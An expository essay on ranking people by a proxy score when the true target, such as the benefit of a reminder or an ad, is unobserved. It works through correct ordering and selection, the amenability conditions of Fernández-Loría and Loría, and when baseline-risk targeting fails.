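# Ranking people by a proxy when the true target is unobserved: when the order stays correct and when it fails

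## The ranking problem and what a correct order requires

Ranking by proxy means ordering people by something a decision maker can predict or measure, because the outcome that matters to them is unobserved. Advertisers, colleges, courts and employers all do it. For example, students at a college must renew their financial-aid applications every year, and some will miss the deadline. Staff have time to remind only half the students. The college wants to remind the half who would gain most, but it does not know who they are. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studies this problem with data from a field experiment at community colleges in New York City.

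The college does have a file on each student, with age, grades, enrolment status and so on. It can use data from past years to build a model that predicts how likely each student is to file on time without a reminder, then rank students by that prediction. The prediction is a *proxy score* that stands in for the *true target*, the quantity the college wants to rank on. It is not obvious even which end of the list to start from. Students who are unlikely to file have the most room to improve, but some have left the college and a text message won't bring them back. Students who are likely to file may need only a small push, but many would have filed anyway.

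### Why the true target goes unobserved

In the college's case, the true target is a difference between two outcomes. Statisticians describe this with *potential outcomes*, a framework they usually credit to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Each student has an outcome with the reminder, $Y(1)$, and an outcome without it, $Y(0)$, where each is 1 if the student files on time and 0 if not. The effect of the reminder on that student is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. The college either sends the reminder or doesn't, so it sees only one of the two outcomes and never the difference.

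*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named the impossibility of observing the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The test at the end gives a score under the programme the student took, and no score exists for the other. Flicking a light switch and comparing the room before and after shows the switch's effect only if the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and Holland points out that someone whose lights had been flickering all evening would have reason to doubt that. The corresponding assumption is poor for students, because a student who gets no reminder this year and one next year is a year older by then, with different courses and perhaps a different job.

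Averages offer a way round. Suppose the college takes 100 students with similar files, draws lots, and reminds 50 of them. If 30 of the reminded students file and 25 of the others do, the estimated effect for students of this kind is 10 percentage points. The general quantity is

$$b(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,],$$

the average difference the intervention makes for people with features $x$. The papers call it the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE; the plainer word is *benefit*. It belongs to a kind of person more than to a person. A benefit of 10 points fits a group in which the reminder moves ten students in a hundred to file, and it fits equally well a group in which it moves fifteen and puts five off. Effects can still differ among people with identical features, as Fernández-Loría, Provost, Anderton and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*,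 acknowledge, and no ranking built on those features can separate them.

The college can sometimes run an experiment to estimate average benefits and rank by the result. *The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) lists several obstacles. The intervention may be new, or the experiment may be unethical or too expensive. A company that can afford to target only 1% of its customers may have no budget left for randomising. Even a well-run trial may be too small. An advertising campaign might change the behaviour of 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, and working out which kinds of people those are takes far more data than establishing that they exist. So decision makers use quantities that are easier to estimate, most commonly the outcome they expect without the intervention.

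Need and merit are unobserved for another reason. How ill a patient is, or how well an employee works, is a fact about one world rather than a comparison between two, but nobody has recorded it, and the data contain only a proxy. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give examples from systems in use. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but the data show arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. Employers want to predict job performance, but the models learn from sales figures for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. The difference between such a record and the fact it stands in for is label error. Social scientists often use such proxies too, but mostly to study groups. Wang and colleagues argue that the mismatch can do far more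 harm when the output is a decision about one individual.

The remedies differ too. An employer could sit in on a tutor's lessons for a month and learn a good deal that client ratings leave out, but could not see how the same tutor would have taught that month without a training course. Randomly assigning tutors to the course would allow the employer to estimate its average effect, but would not correct bad ratings. A trial that measures a programme's effect on arrests has both problems, because it estimates only an average benefit and counts arrests when the aim was to reduce crime. Wang and colleagues also raise a less clear case, in which "performance" has no agreed definition, so better measurement would not settle who ranks above whom.

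### Correct ordering and correct selection

Suppose for the moment that the true target is well defined, and write $b_i$ for person $i$'s true target and $s_i$ for the proxy score. The proxy gives a *correct ordering* when, for every pair of people $i$ and $j$,

$$s_i > s_j \iff b_i > b_j.$$

It gives a *correct selection* for a particular $k$ when the $k$ people with the highest scores are the $k$ people with the highest true targets. Fernández-Loría and Loría call these properties unbiased ordering and unbiased classification. Neither requires $s_i$ to equal $b_i$, or even to be in the same units.

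Any strictly increasing function of the true target orders people correctly, because it gives higher scores to people with higher targets. Doubling every benefit, cubing it or adding 40 to it therefore leaves the order unchanged. Conversely, if a score orders everyone correctly, people with equal targets must have equal scores and people with higher targets must have higher scores, so the score is a strictly increasing function of the target. A score that only sorts people into "high", "medium" and "low" bands is flat within each band, so it cannot order the people inside one, even if it puts everyone in the right band.

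Fernández-Loría and Loría prove that correct ordering guarantees correct selection for every $k$. If the proxy's top $k$ left out someone who belonged there, it would include someone who did not, and that person would have a higher score but a lower true target, which a correct order rules out. Correct selection for one $k$ does not guarantee correct selection for others. Their *Causal Scoring* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, includes a score that selects exactly the right people at one cut-off, but no threshold on that score separates the people whose benefit exceeds 3 from everyone else.

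An example with five students illustrates all of this. Their true benefits are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 percentage points, and three proxies score them as follows.

| Student | True benefit | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 2 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Cleo | 4 | 30 | 31 | 10 |
| Dan | 7 | 31 | 30 | 90 |
| Eva | 11 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

Proxy A's numbers are very poor estimates of benefit. Ana's is ten times too large, the gap between Cleo and Dan is 1 point instead of 3, and the gap between Dan and Eva is 59 points instead of 4. But the order is correct, so the college will choose the right students no matter how many it can remind. Proxy B is identical except that Cleo and Dan are swapped.

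The usual summary of how well two orderings agree is the Kendall rank correlation. It goes through every pair of people, counts the pairs on which the orderings agree ($C$) and the pairs on which they disagree ($D$), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five students make ten pairs. Proxy A puts all ten in the correct order, so its coefficient is 1. Proxy B puts one pair, Cleo and Dan, in the wrong order, so its coefficient is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. The coefficient uses only the direction of each comparison, so strictly increasing transformations of either variable leave it unchanged. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall tau metric* lists this property.

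Whether a coefficient of 0.8 reflects a small fault depends on the budget. With one reminder to send, ranking by Proxy B correctly selects Eva, and with three it correctly selects Eva, Cleo and Dan. With two, it selects Eva and Cleo, wrongly leaving out Dan. The next table gives the total true benefit of the selections made with each proxy.

| Reminders available | Best possible | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
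|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Proxy C reverses the order of the three students who gain least, and also that of Dan and Eva. It therefore puts four of the ten pairs in the wrong order, and its coefficient is only 0.2. Yet if there are exactly two reminders to send, ranking by Proxy C gets them to the right two students, while ranking by Proxy B does not.

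This is partly because Kendall's coefficient gives every swapped pair the same weight. If Proxy B had swapped Dan and Eva instead, the coefficient would again be 0.8, but the error would appear at one reminder and lose 4 points. If it had swapped Ana and Ben, the error would appear only at four reminders and lose 1 point. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses position-weighted versions of the measure, which Kumar and Vassilvitskii introduced, so that swapping the first two universities in a league table counts for more than swapping numbers 99 and 100. That suits a reader who looks mainly at the top of a list, but a college with a fixed budget is hurt only by mistakes that change who gets a reminder. If it can remind 5,000 of 10,000 students, their order within the first 5,000 doesn't matter.

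### Predicting well and deciding well

Proxy A is a bad estimate that leads to good decisions. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that such cases are not oddities, because estimating an effect and acting on it are separate tasks with separate measures of success. They imagine a firm that will send an offer to any customer whose probability of buying would rise by at least 1% as a result. Greatly overestimating the effect does no harm if the true effect is well above 1%, but slightly underestimating it does harm if the estimate falls below 1% when the true effect does not.

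The standard measure for estimates is mean squared error, the average of $(\hat b_i - b_i)^2$, where $\hat b_i$ is the estimated benefit. For decisions it is regret, which is how much worse the outcome is than the best available choice would have given. When filling $k$ places, regret is the total true benefit of the best $k$ people minus that of the $k$ people chosen. Suppose the college has a fourth score, a careful estimate that is exactly right for Ana, Ben and Eva but puts Cleo at 5.6 and Dan at 5.4. Its mean squared error is about 1, compared with about 1,535 for Proxy A. If the college has two reminders to send, however, using the careful estimate means choosing Eva and Cleo, with a regret of 3 points, while using Proxy A results in no regret.

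The difference between estimating benefits accurately and making good decisions can persist at a scale few organisations will ever reach, although in theory it fades as data accumulate, because perfect estimates of every benefit would also produce perfect decisions. Fernández-Loría, Provost and their co-authors compared three kinds of model for choosing which playlist-generating algorithm the music service Spotify should use for each listener to maximise the number of songs streamed. The first kind predicted streaming under each algorithm, the second predicted each algorithm's effect relative to a baseline, and the third learned directly which algorithm was best for whom. The third kind performed best, even with more than half a billion training observations. The study was about choosing a treatment for each listener, not ranking listeners, so it doesn't show that proxies rank people well.

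An accurate model can also fail to help if it predicts the wrong quantity. Wang and colleagues describe a student who plans to move to another city and whom a model therefore correctly rates as very likely to drop out. A second student is at risk because of poor grades. The model could be right about both and give them the same score, but extra support would help the second student much more. A better drop-out model would not fix this, because the college needs to rank students by how much the support would help them rather than by their risk of dropping out.

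A correct order is not always enough, however. Suppose a college has no fixed number of places and wants to remind every student whose benefit exceeds 3 points. Proxy A doesn't show where to stop, because nothing in its scores indicates that the 3-point cutoff falls between Ben's 12 and Cleo's 30. The order also doesn't show whether reminders help at all. If all five benefits were 12 points lower, every reminder would do harm, and Proxy A would still rank the students correctly. Another problem arises when some students take more staff time to reach than others. Suppose Dan takes one hour and Eva takes two. Dan's benefit per hour is 7 and Eva's is 5.5, so Dan should come first, but dividing Proxy A's scores by the same hours puts Eva ahead, 45 to 31. Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that budgets with varying costs need more than a list sorted by effect, and they insist that effect estimates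 remain important for evaluating a policy once someone has chosen it.

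## The conditions under which a proxy preserves the order

In the example of the five students, Proxy A's scores happen to rise with benefit. A college using a real score cannot observe the benefits, so it needs some reason to expect the same pattern. Fernández-Loría and Loría propose as a reason that the score and the benefit may both depend on the same unobserved trait.

Suppose a marketing team finds that people who recently browsed websites about bags respond more to an ad for bags. People who are interested in bags browse more and are also easier to persuade, so browsing is a sign of interest rather than the cause of the response. Buying bags without having seen the ad is another sign of interest. If interest is the reason the ad works better on some people than on others, a model that predicts purchases without the ad will rank people by interest, and therefore by how much the ad affects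 them, even if nobody has collected data on the ad's effects.

Some evidence suggests that effects vary with traits of this kind. Fernández-Loría and Loría cite an experiment in which Bauer and colleagues offered a fashion retailer's customers a discount worded as something they could lose. The estimated effects correlated with the customers' loss aversion, which the researchers inferred from behaviour. But the effects may also vary with other traits, and much of the theory depends on how many such traits there are.

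### How the theory developed

The idea grew out of work on the narrower problem of deciding which people are worth treating. In *Causal Classification*, Fernández-Loría and Provost showed that a model predicting outcomes can lead to better intervention decisions than a model estimating effects, if outcomes are informative about effects. Outcome models also did well in a real online advertising application. Their *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (2025, a working paper since 2019) made a similar case for confounded effect estimates, which are distorted because treated and untreated people differed in unmeasured ways.

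In 2022 Fernández-Loría and Loría studied the whole ranking rather than a single dividing line. Their "rank preservation assumption" is that the proxy orders people correctly, and they proved that a proxy must satisfy it to allow the best possible decisions at every cutoff on benefit. Proxy B swaps Cleo and Dan, so it fails when the cutoff is Dan's benefit of 7. Any cutoff on its scores that admits Dan also admits Cleo, whose benefit is lower.

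The 2022 version explained why the ranks would match, rather than assuming that they do, by deriving the match from two conditions on a latent variable, "latent independence" and "latent monotonicity". Under the title *Causal Scoring*, Fernández-Loría and Loría then presented ordering as one of three uses of a score, alongside estimating effects and sorting people into high-effect and low-effect groups. In April 2025 they named the latent variable *amenability*, a person's proclivity to be influenced by an intervention. Their October 2025 revision, *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation*, instead uses the term dominant moderator, a trait that accounts for most of the variation in benefit. The April version has the most compact statement of the conditions.

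### The three assumptions

Let $S$ be the quantity that the model predicts. For the college, $S$ is 1 if a student files on time without a reminder and 0 if not. The proxy score for people with features $x$ is the average of $S$ among them, $s(x) = E[S \mid X = x]$. A real model only estimates this average, but the first theoretical question is whether the exact average would rank people correctly. Let $A$ be amenability. Students with the same features $x$ can differ in amenability, so each $x$ has a distribution of $A$.

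*Amenability dominance* connects the latent factor to benefit:

$$b(x_i) > b(x_j) \iff A \mid x_i \succ A \mid x_j.$$

The symbol $\succ$ stands for stochastic dominance. It means that people with features $x_i$ are at least as likely as people with features $x_j$ to exceed any given level of amenability, and more likely to exceed some levels. So one kind of person benefits more than another exactly when their distribution of amenability stochastically dominates the other's.

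*Amenability mediation* requires features to predict $S$ only through amenability:

$$E[S \mid A, X] = E[S \mid A].$$

Suppose some students live with parents who fill in the forms for them. These students file on time without a reminder, but they are no easier to influence with one. Living at home would then predict filing even among students with the same amenability, so mediation would fail.

*Amenability monotonicity* requires $E[S \mid A]$ to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in $A$. In the decreasing case, the college would start with the lowest scores. If $E[S \mid A]$ rose with amenability and then fell, people with quite different amenability could have the same score, and neither end of the list would be the right place to start.

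### The proof, and what it needs

In the increasing case, let $f(a) = E[S \mid A = a]$ be the expected value of $S$ at amenability $a$. The proof starts from two kinds of people with $b(x_i) > b(x_j)$.

1. By dominance, the distribution of $A$ given $x_i$ stochastically dominates the distribution given $x_j$.
2. By monotonicity, $f$ is strictly increasing. A strictly increasing function has a higher average under the dominating distribution, as long as the averages are finite, so $E[f(A) \mid x_i] > E[f(A) \mid x_j]$.
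3. By mediation, $f(A)$ equals $E[S \mid A, X]$. The inequality therefore compares the averages of $E[S \mid A, X]$ for the two kinds of people.
4. By the law of total expectation, averaging $E[S \mid A, X]$ over amenability gives the overall average of $S$, which is the score. Hence $s(x_i) > s(x_j)$.

Suppose, for example, that amenability is either low or high. Without a reminder, 30% of low-amenability students and 60% of high-amenability students file on time. A reminder raises the first rate by 2 percentage points and the second by 12. If 80% of students with good grades have high amenability, their score is $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 30 = 54$ and their benefit is $0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 2 = 10$. If 40% of students with poor grades have high amenability, their score is 42 and their benefit is 6. The scores are several times larger than the benefits, but they rank the two groups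 correctly.

The published proof by Fernández-Loría and Loría differs slightly. It goes from higher benefit to higher *average* amenability, and from there to a higher average of $S$. But a higher average of $A$ doesn't guarantee a higher average of $S$. Suppose $S$ is spending without an ad, and its expected value is $\sqrt{A}$. If everyone of one kind has amenability 2, their average $S$ is 1.41. If people of another kind are evenly split between 0 and 5, their average amenability is higher, at 2.5, but their average $S$ is 1.12.

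The theorem still holds because its dominance assumption rules out such a pair. The mixed kind is less likely than the uniform kind to have an amenability above 1 and more likely to have one above 3, so neither distribution dominates the other. Dominance is a demanding assumption, though, because it has to hold for every two kinds of people whose benefits differ. If benefit in this example were equal to $A$, the mixed kind would benefit more but score lower on the proxy. The order would be wrong even though one shared trait fully explained both the benefit and the proxy, and both rose with it.

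A smaller problem is that people with equal benefits can have different scores. Correct ordering, as defined earlier, requires their scores to be equal, but the proof covers only unequal benefits. The assumptions don't guarantee equal scores either, because when two kinds of people have equal benefits, dominance implies only that neither distribution dominates the other. For example, suppose everyone of one kind has amenability 2 and people of another kind are evenly split between 0 and 4. If benefit equals $A$, both kinds have a benefit of 2. If the expected value of $S$ is $A^2$, their scores are 4 and 8. All three assumptions hold for these two kinds, yet the score ranks one above the other.

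The assumptions guarantee that a person with a higher score has at least as high a benefit, so two students with different scores can still have the same benefit. A college with a fixed number of reminders gets the same total benefit whichever of the two it chooses. The tie would matter to a college that wanted to draw lots among students with equal claims, or to anyone who took a gap in scores as proof of a gap in benefit.

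The 2022 version avoids the problem with an extra assumption about how features relate to the latent variable. Fernández-Loría and Loría assume there that

$$A \mid X = \mu(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation that doesn't depend on $X$. Features can then move the distribution of $A$ up or down but cannot change its shape, which excludes the mixed and uniform kinds above. They also assume that features are informative about the intervention's effect only through $A$. With $g(a)$ for the expected effect at amenability $a$, and with $f$ and $g$ both differentiable, they show that as features change,

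$$\frac{ds}{db} = \frac{E[f'(A) \mid X = x]}{E[g'(A) \mid X = x]}.$$

If $f$ and $g$ both rise with $A$, both averages are positive, so the score rises whenever the benefit does. Two kinds of people with the same benefit must have the same $\mu$, and therefore the same score. This result assumes that amenability varies by exactly the same amount within every group of people who share the same features, which is hard to believe of many populations.

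### Why ordering takes less than estimation

Estimating a benefit requires a score that equals the benefit for every kind of person. Analysts with records of past treatment usually justify such a score by assuming *unconfoundedness*, which means that among people with the same features, who got the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. The ordering conditions don't require records of anyone who got the treatment.

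Fernández-Loría and Loría prove that their conditions are weaker than any set of conditions that would make the score a valid estimate. Suppose the score equals the benefit, and choose $A = b(X)$, so that the latent factor is the benefit itself. Everyone with the same features then has the same $A$, and dominance holds trivially. Mediation holds because the expected value of $S$ is $b(X)$, which $A$ determines. Monotonicity holds because that expected value equals $A$. The assumptions for estimating the effect therefore imply the assumptions for ranking by it. The students with a score of 54 and a benefit of 10 are a counterexample to the converse.

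A weaker condition may be no easier to check. Suppose the college has never sent a reminder. It knows every student's features and whether each one filed, and from this it can learn the scores. But its records would be the same whether reminders help mostly students who were already fairly likely to file or mostly students who were unlikely to. No analysis of those records could show which is true, even though the best students to remind are at opposite ends of the list in the two cases.

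The college could learn more from an experiment by comparing the average effect among high scorers with that among low scorers. Fernández-Loría and Loría point out that this generally takes much less experimental data than training a model to predict each student's benefit. It would still test only the ranking, not the conditions behind it, because nobody measures $A$. Without an experiment, the college has to argue for the conditions from what it knows about students. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare this to unconfoundedness, which researchers also have to defend by argument when they cannot randomise. The comparison is fair, but it likens the ordering conditions to an assumption that many researchers already distrust.

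### How two traits can reverse the order

A proxy can rank people in the wrong order even when every trait that raises their benefit also raises their score. Arguments for a proxy often establish only that the traits move both in the same direction. Suppose a person's benefit is $L_1 + L_2$ and the proxy score is $L_1 + 0.2L_2$. The second trait counts for much less in the score than in the benefit, so a person who benefits mainly through that trait can score below someone who benefits less.

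| Person | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Benefit | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.8 |

Q benefits more than P but has a lower score. P leads by 2 on the first trait and Q leads by 4 on the second, which puts Q ahead on benefit. In the score, Q's lead on the second trait counts for only 0.8, less than P's lead of 2 on the first. With these weights, the score reverses such a pair whenever Q's lead on the second trait is larger than P's lead on the first but less than five times as large. If Q had 12 of the second trait instead of 4, Q's score would be 3.4, above P's 3, and the order would be correct.

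Fernández-Loría and Loría describe a realistic case of such a mismatch. Purchasing power may strongly affect whether an ad leads someone to buy a product but barely affect whether it leads them to visit the website. An advertiser who ranks people by the ad's effect on visits would then favour interested people with little money over slightly less interested people who can afford the product.

Which of the three assumptions fails depends on the choice of $A$. If $A$ is the first trait, dominance fails, because P has more of it and benefits less. If $A$ is the sum of the two traits, dominance holds but mediation fails. Someone with traits (0, 3) has the same sum as P but a score of 0.6 instead of 3, so the features that distinguish these two people still help to predict $S$ after the sum is known. No choice of $A$ satisfies all three assumptions, because together they imply that the proxy ranks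 Q above P, when it actually ranks P above Q.

The order can also be correct when the assumptions fail for a particular trait. Suppose a third person, R, has traits (3, 1), and $A$ is again the first trait. P and R have equal amenability but different benefits and scores, so both dominance and mediation fail. Yet R has both the higher benefit, 4 against 3, and the higher score, 3.2 against 3. For a trait chosen in advance, then, the conditions are sufficient for a correct order but not necessary.

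### Does a single factor assume the conclusion?

A sceptic could say that the theory comes close to assuming what it sets out to prove. Amenability is a person's tendency to be influenced, and benefit is how much the intervention influences people like them on average. In the April paper's model of yes-or-no choices, Fernández-Loría and Loría define amenability as the probability that someone is just short of acting, which in that model equals the benefit. When amenability equals benefit, mediation and monotonicity together amount to the claim that the score rises with benefit.

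The choice $A = b(X)$, which showed that the conditions are weaker than those for estimation, also makes the objection exact. If a score ranks everyone correctly, it must be a strictly increasing function of benefit, so all three assumptions hold with $A = b(X)$. Leaving ties aside, *some* latent factor therefore satisfies the assumptions exactly when the ranking is correct, so claiming only that such a factor exists just restates that the ranking is correct.

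The theory makes a testable claim about customers when someone names a specific factor beforehand, such as "interest in bags". An analyst can then check whether interest is what makes people respond to the ad, whether people buy bags for reasons unrelated to responsiveness, and whether some other trait matters as much. None of this can be checked if the factor is called "amenability" and not described further.

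In reply to a milder form of the objection, Fernández-Loría and Loría accept that mediation and monotonicity may be too strict in practice, but argue that a score can still be useful if it correlates strongly with amenability. Because noise affects any real ranking, they add, a well-estimated proxy can rank people better than a poor estimate of the target itself. Their April paper describes the framework as best suited to settings where a single trait largely drives the variation in benefit, which is a much easier condition to meet than a single trait driving all of it.

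A dominant moderator can limit how large the score's ranking errors are. Suppose the score ranks people perfectly by the dominant trait's contribution to their benefit, and all the other traits together can raise or lower anyone's benefit by at most 1 percentage point. The other traits can then change the gap between two people by at most 2 points. The score may therefore get many close pairs wrong, but it never ranks someone above a person whose benefit is at least 2 points higher. This limit doesn't apply to P and Q, because the second trait contributes 4 of Q's 5 points.

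A strong correlation between proxy and target is a looser condition, and it can still leave many pairs in the wrong order. If the two traits in the earlier example are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the score $L_1 + 0.2L_2$ has a correlation of 0.83 with the benefit $L_1 + L_2$. It puts about 81% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random ordering. The score does better when people with more of one trait tend to have more of the other, because the two traits then behave more like one. With a correlation of 0.8 between the traits, it gets about 93% of pairs right. Fernández-Loría and Loría find the same tendency in simulations with two and six traits.

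Ranking 81% of pairs correctly would be a large improvement for a college whose only alternative is a lottery. But the college could not calculate that figure from its own records, because the calculation requires the score's correlation with benefit, and the college has never observed benefit. If the second trait lowered the score twice as strongly as the first raised it, that correlation would be −0.32 and the score would rank only about 40% of pairs correctly, which is worse than a lottery.

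## Predicted behaviour without the intervention as the score

Organisations that rank people by proxy often use the baseline prediction, which is what they expect a person to do without an intervention. Advertisers target people with a high predicted chance of buying, subscription companies send retention offers to the customers they think most likely to leave, and public agencies often give services to the people at highest risk of a bad outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a US programme that predicts how long each unemployment claimant will stay on benefits and requires those with the longest predictions to attend employment and training services. It also describes the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities have used to rank homeless people for housing by vulnerability. Hospitals can also rank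 patients by baseline risk, and richer data often improves the predictions, according to *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025).

Advertisers start with the people most likely to buy without help, while retention teams and public agencies start with the people least likely to stay subscribed or find a job without help. Fernández-Loría and Loría use a standard model of yes-or-no choices to show that both approaches can be right.

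### A push towards a threshold

In the model, each person has a utility $U$, which measures how much they favour acting over not acting. They act if $U$ is above zero. The intervention adds a positive push $d$, the same for everyone, so a person who gets it acts if $U + d$ is above zero. The push therefore changes the decision only of people whose utility lies between $-d$ and 0. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare the problem to a prankster at a swimming pool who has one chance to push a friend in and should choose someone standing near the edge.

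Nobody observes $U$, but a person's features are informative about it. Let $m$ be the average utility of people with the same features, and suppose that individual utilities are scattered around $m$ in a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The chance that such a person acts without the intervention is then

$$L(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

where $L$ is the logistic function. With the intervention the chance is $L(m + d)$. The proxy score is $L(m)$, and the benefit is

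$$b(m) = L(m + d) - L(m).$$

The score always rises with $m$, but the benefit rises only until $m = -d/2$ and then falls. The slope of the benefit is $L'(m + d) - L'(m)$, where $L'$ is the height of the bell curve, which peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. The two heights are equal at $m = -d/2$, where $m$ and $m + d$ are equally far from zero. When $m$ is lower than this, $m + d$ is closer to zero than $m$ is, so the slope is positive. When $m$ is higher, $m + d$ is farther from zero, so the slope is negative.

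The next table shows the results for a push of $d = 0.5$.

| Chance of acting without the push | Chance with the push | Benefit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 28% | 39.1% | 11.1 |
| 44% | 56.4% | 12.4 |
| 60% | 71.2% | 11.2 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |

In their earlier paper, Fernández-Loría and Loría call the people at the top of such a table "Lost Causes", because they are unlikely to act even with the intervention, and the people at the bottom "Sure Things".

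Fernández-Loría and Loría prove that the peak appears with any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of utility, not just the logistic, provided that features move the distribution's centre without changing its shape. If the shape also changes, groups with the same score can respond differently. Suppose everyone in one group of consumers is mildly interested in a product and has about a 10% chance of buying it. In another group, one person in ten is a regular customer who will buy it anyway, and the other nine have no interest. Both groups have a score of 10%, but the push in the table would raise purchases by 5.5 points in the first group and by almost nothing in the second. An advertiser with records of past purchases could identify the regulars, but one without them would treat the two groups as equally good targets.

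### Which end of the list to start from

If acting is rare enough that everyone's score is below the peak, a higher score means a higher benefit, and the organisation should start at the top of the list. This is the usual situation in advertising. When fewer than 1% of consumers buy a product, even those most likely to buy may have only a 10% chance of buying. If acting is common enough that everyone's score is above the peak, the organisation should start at the bottom. When the action is staying subscribed, most people do it from one month to the next, so the model supports the usual practice of sending retention offers to the subscribers most likely to leave.

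When scores fall on both sides of the peak, neither order is correct. This was probably the case at the college in New York. Athey and colleagues report that about 37% of students filed on time without the reminders in the first year of the experiment, which suggests that some students were well below the peak and others well above it. Their preferred model also assumes a constant push, and it favours students with intermediate predictions.

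The peak's location depends on the strength of the push. It is at a baseline of 44% with $d = 0.5$, 27% with $d = 2$, and about 5% with $d = 6$. A very strong intervention gets nearly everyone to act, so a person's benefit is roughly the chance that they would not have acted otherwise. Starting with the people least likely to act is then correct for almost the whole population. A weak intervention can only bring people over the threshold if they are already close to it.

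This helps explain when an agency can simply give services to the people at highest risk. Liu and colleagues discuss a programme in Los Angeles County that uses records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, and offers those people cash to prevent it. They argue that prediction is enough if the money works so well that differences in its effect between people hardly matter. Targeting by risk is harder to justify in the unemployment programme. Black and others, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that claimants' predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. Their predictions were better than those of earlier models from other states, but this did not solve the problem.

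An agency may still have a good reason to put high-risk people first if it believes that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even when others would gain more from it. Need is then the true target, and baseline risk measures need much more directly than it measures benefit. Liu and colleagues accept this reasoning but want agencies to state it openly, because an agency that defends the same ranking as the most efficient use of its money makes a factual claim that may be false.

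### Why a small top group is the riskiest selection

If the scores extend past the point where the benefit peaks, the ranking mistakes begin at the very top of the list, so selecting only a few people there does not avoid them. Fernández-Loría and Loría give an example with $d = 0.5$ and scores from 0% to 60%. The person with a score of 60% has a benefit of 11.2 points, the same as someone with a score of 28.8%, and everyone in between benefits more.

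If the organisation can include everyone with a score of 28.8% or more, it selects correctly, because everyone it includes benefits by at least 11.2 points and everyone it leaves out benefits by less. If it can include only the people above 50%, it leaves out the people near 44%, who benefit most. If it can include only one person, it chooses the one with a score of 60%, who benefits less than almost everyone else above 28.8%.

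In this example, a wrong choice loses at most 1.2 points of benefit per person, because the benefit falls slowly just after the peak. The loss is much larger if the scores extend higher. With scores up to 90%, the person at the top of the list has a benefit of 3.7 points, less than a third of the maximum. To guarantee a correct selection, the organisation would then have to include everyone with a score above about 6%.

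### Checking the range of scores

The college or the advertiser does not know $d$, so it cannot calculate where the peak is. Fernández-Loría and Loría offer a check that needs only the highest score and an upper bound on the benefit. The organisation has to supply that bound from its experience.

At the peak, the chance of acting is $L(-d/2)$ without the push and $L(d/2)$ with it. These two chances add up to 1, because the logistic curve is symmetric. The difference between them is the largest benefit anyone can have, $b_{\max}$. If two numbers add up to 1 and differ by $b_{\max}$, the smaller one is

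$$\frac{1 - b_{\max}}{2}.$$

The peak is therefore at this baseline. In the table, the largest benefit is 12.4 points, and $(1 - 0.124)/2$ is 43.8%.

Suppose the organisation is confident that nobody's benefit exceeds $b$. Then $(1 - b)/2$ is at or below the true peak. If the highest score is lower than $(1 - b)/2$, everyone is on the rising side, and ranking from high to low orders people correctly. This step needs only a symmetric distribution with one peak, not the logistic formula.

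The guess about $b$ matters little when people rarely act. An upper bound on $b$ of 1 percentage point gives a limit of 49.5%, a bound of 10 points gives 45%, and a bound of 50 points gives 25%. If the highest score is just under 16%, the check succeeds with any bound up to 68 points. An advertiser with a few unusually high scores can also set those people aside and apply the check to everyone else.

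If the highest score is too high for a correct ordering, the organisation may still be able to make a correct selection. It needs to find the lower score at which the benefit equals that of the top scorer, as 28.8% did for 60%. Call the highest score $s_{\max}$ and the average utility behind it $m_{\max}$. The benefit is symmetric around $-d/2$, so the matching utility is $-d - m_{\max}$. The matching score is

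$$c = L(-d - m_{\max}) = 1 - L(m_{\max} + d).$$

This is the chance that the top scorer would fail to act even with the push.

To calculate $c$, the organisation needs to convert its bound $b$ into a push. In the logistic model, a push of $d$ multiplies the odds of acting by $e^d$. If the largest benefit is $b$, the odds at the peak go from $(1 - b)/(1 + b)$ without the push to $(1 + b)/(1 - b)$ with it, so

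$$e^d = \left(\frac{1 + b}{1 - b}\right)^2.$$

Substituting this into the formula for $c$ gives

$$c = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1 + b}{1 - b}\right)^2 \frac{s_{\max}}{1 - s_{\max}}\right]^{-1}.$$

Selection from the top is correct if the cutoff score, which is the lowest score the organisation selects, is below $c$.

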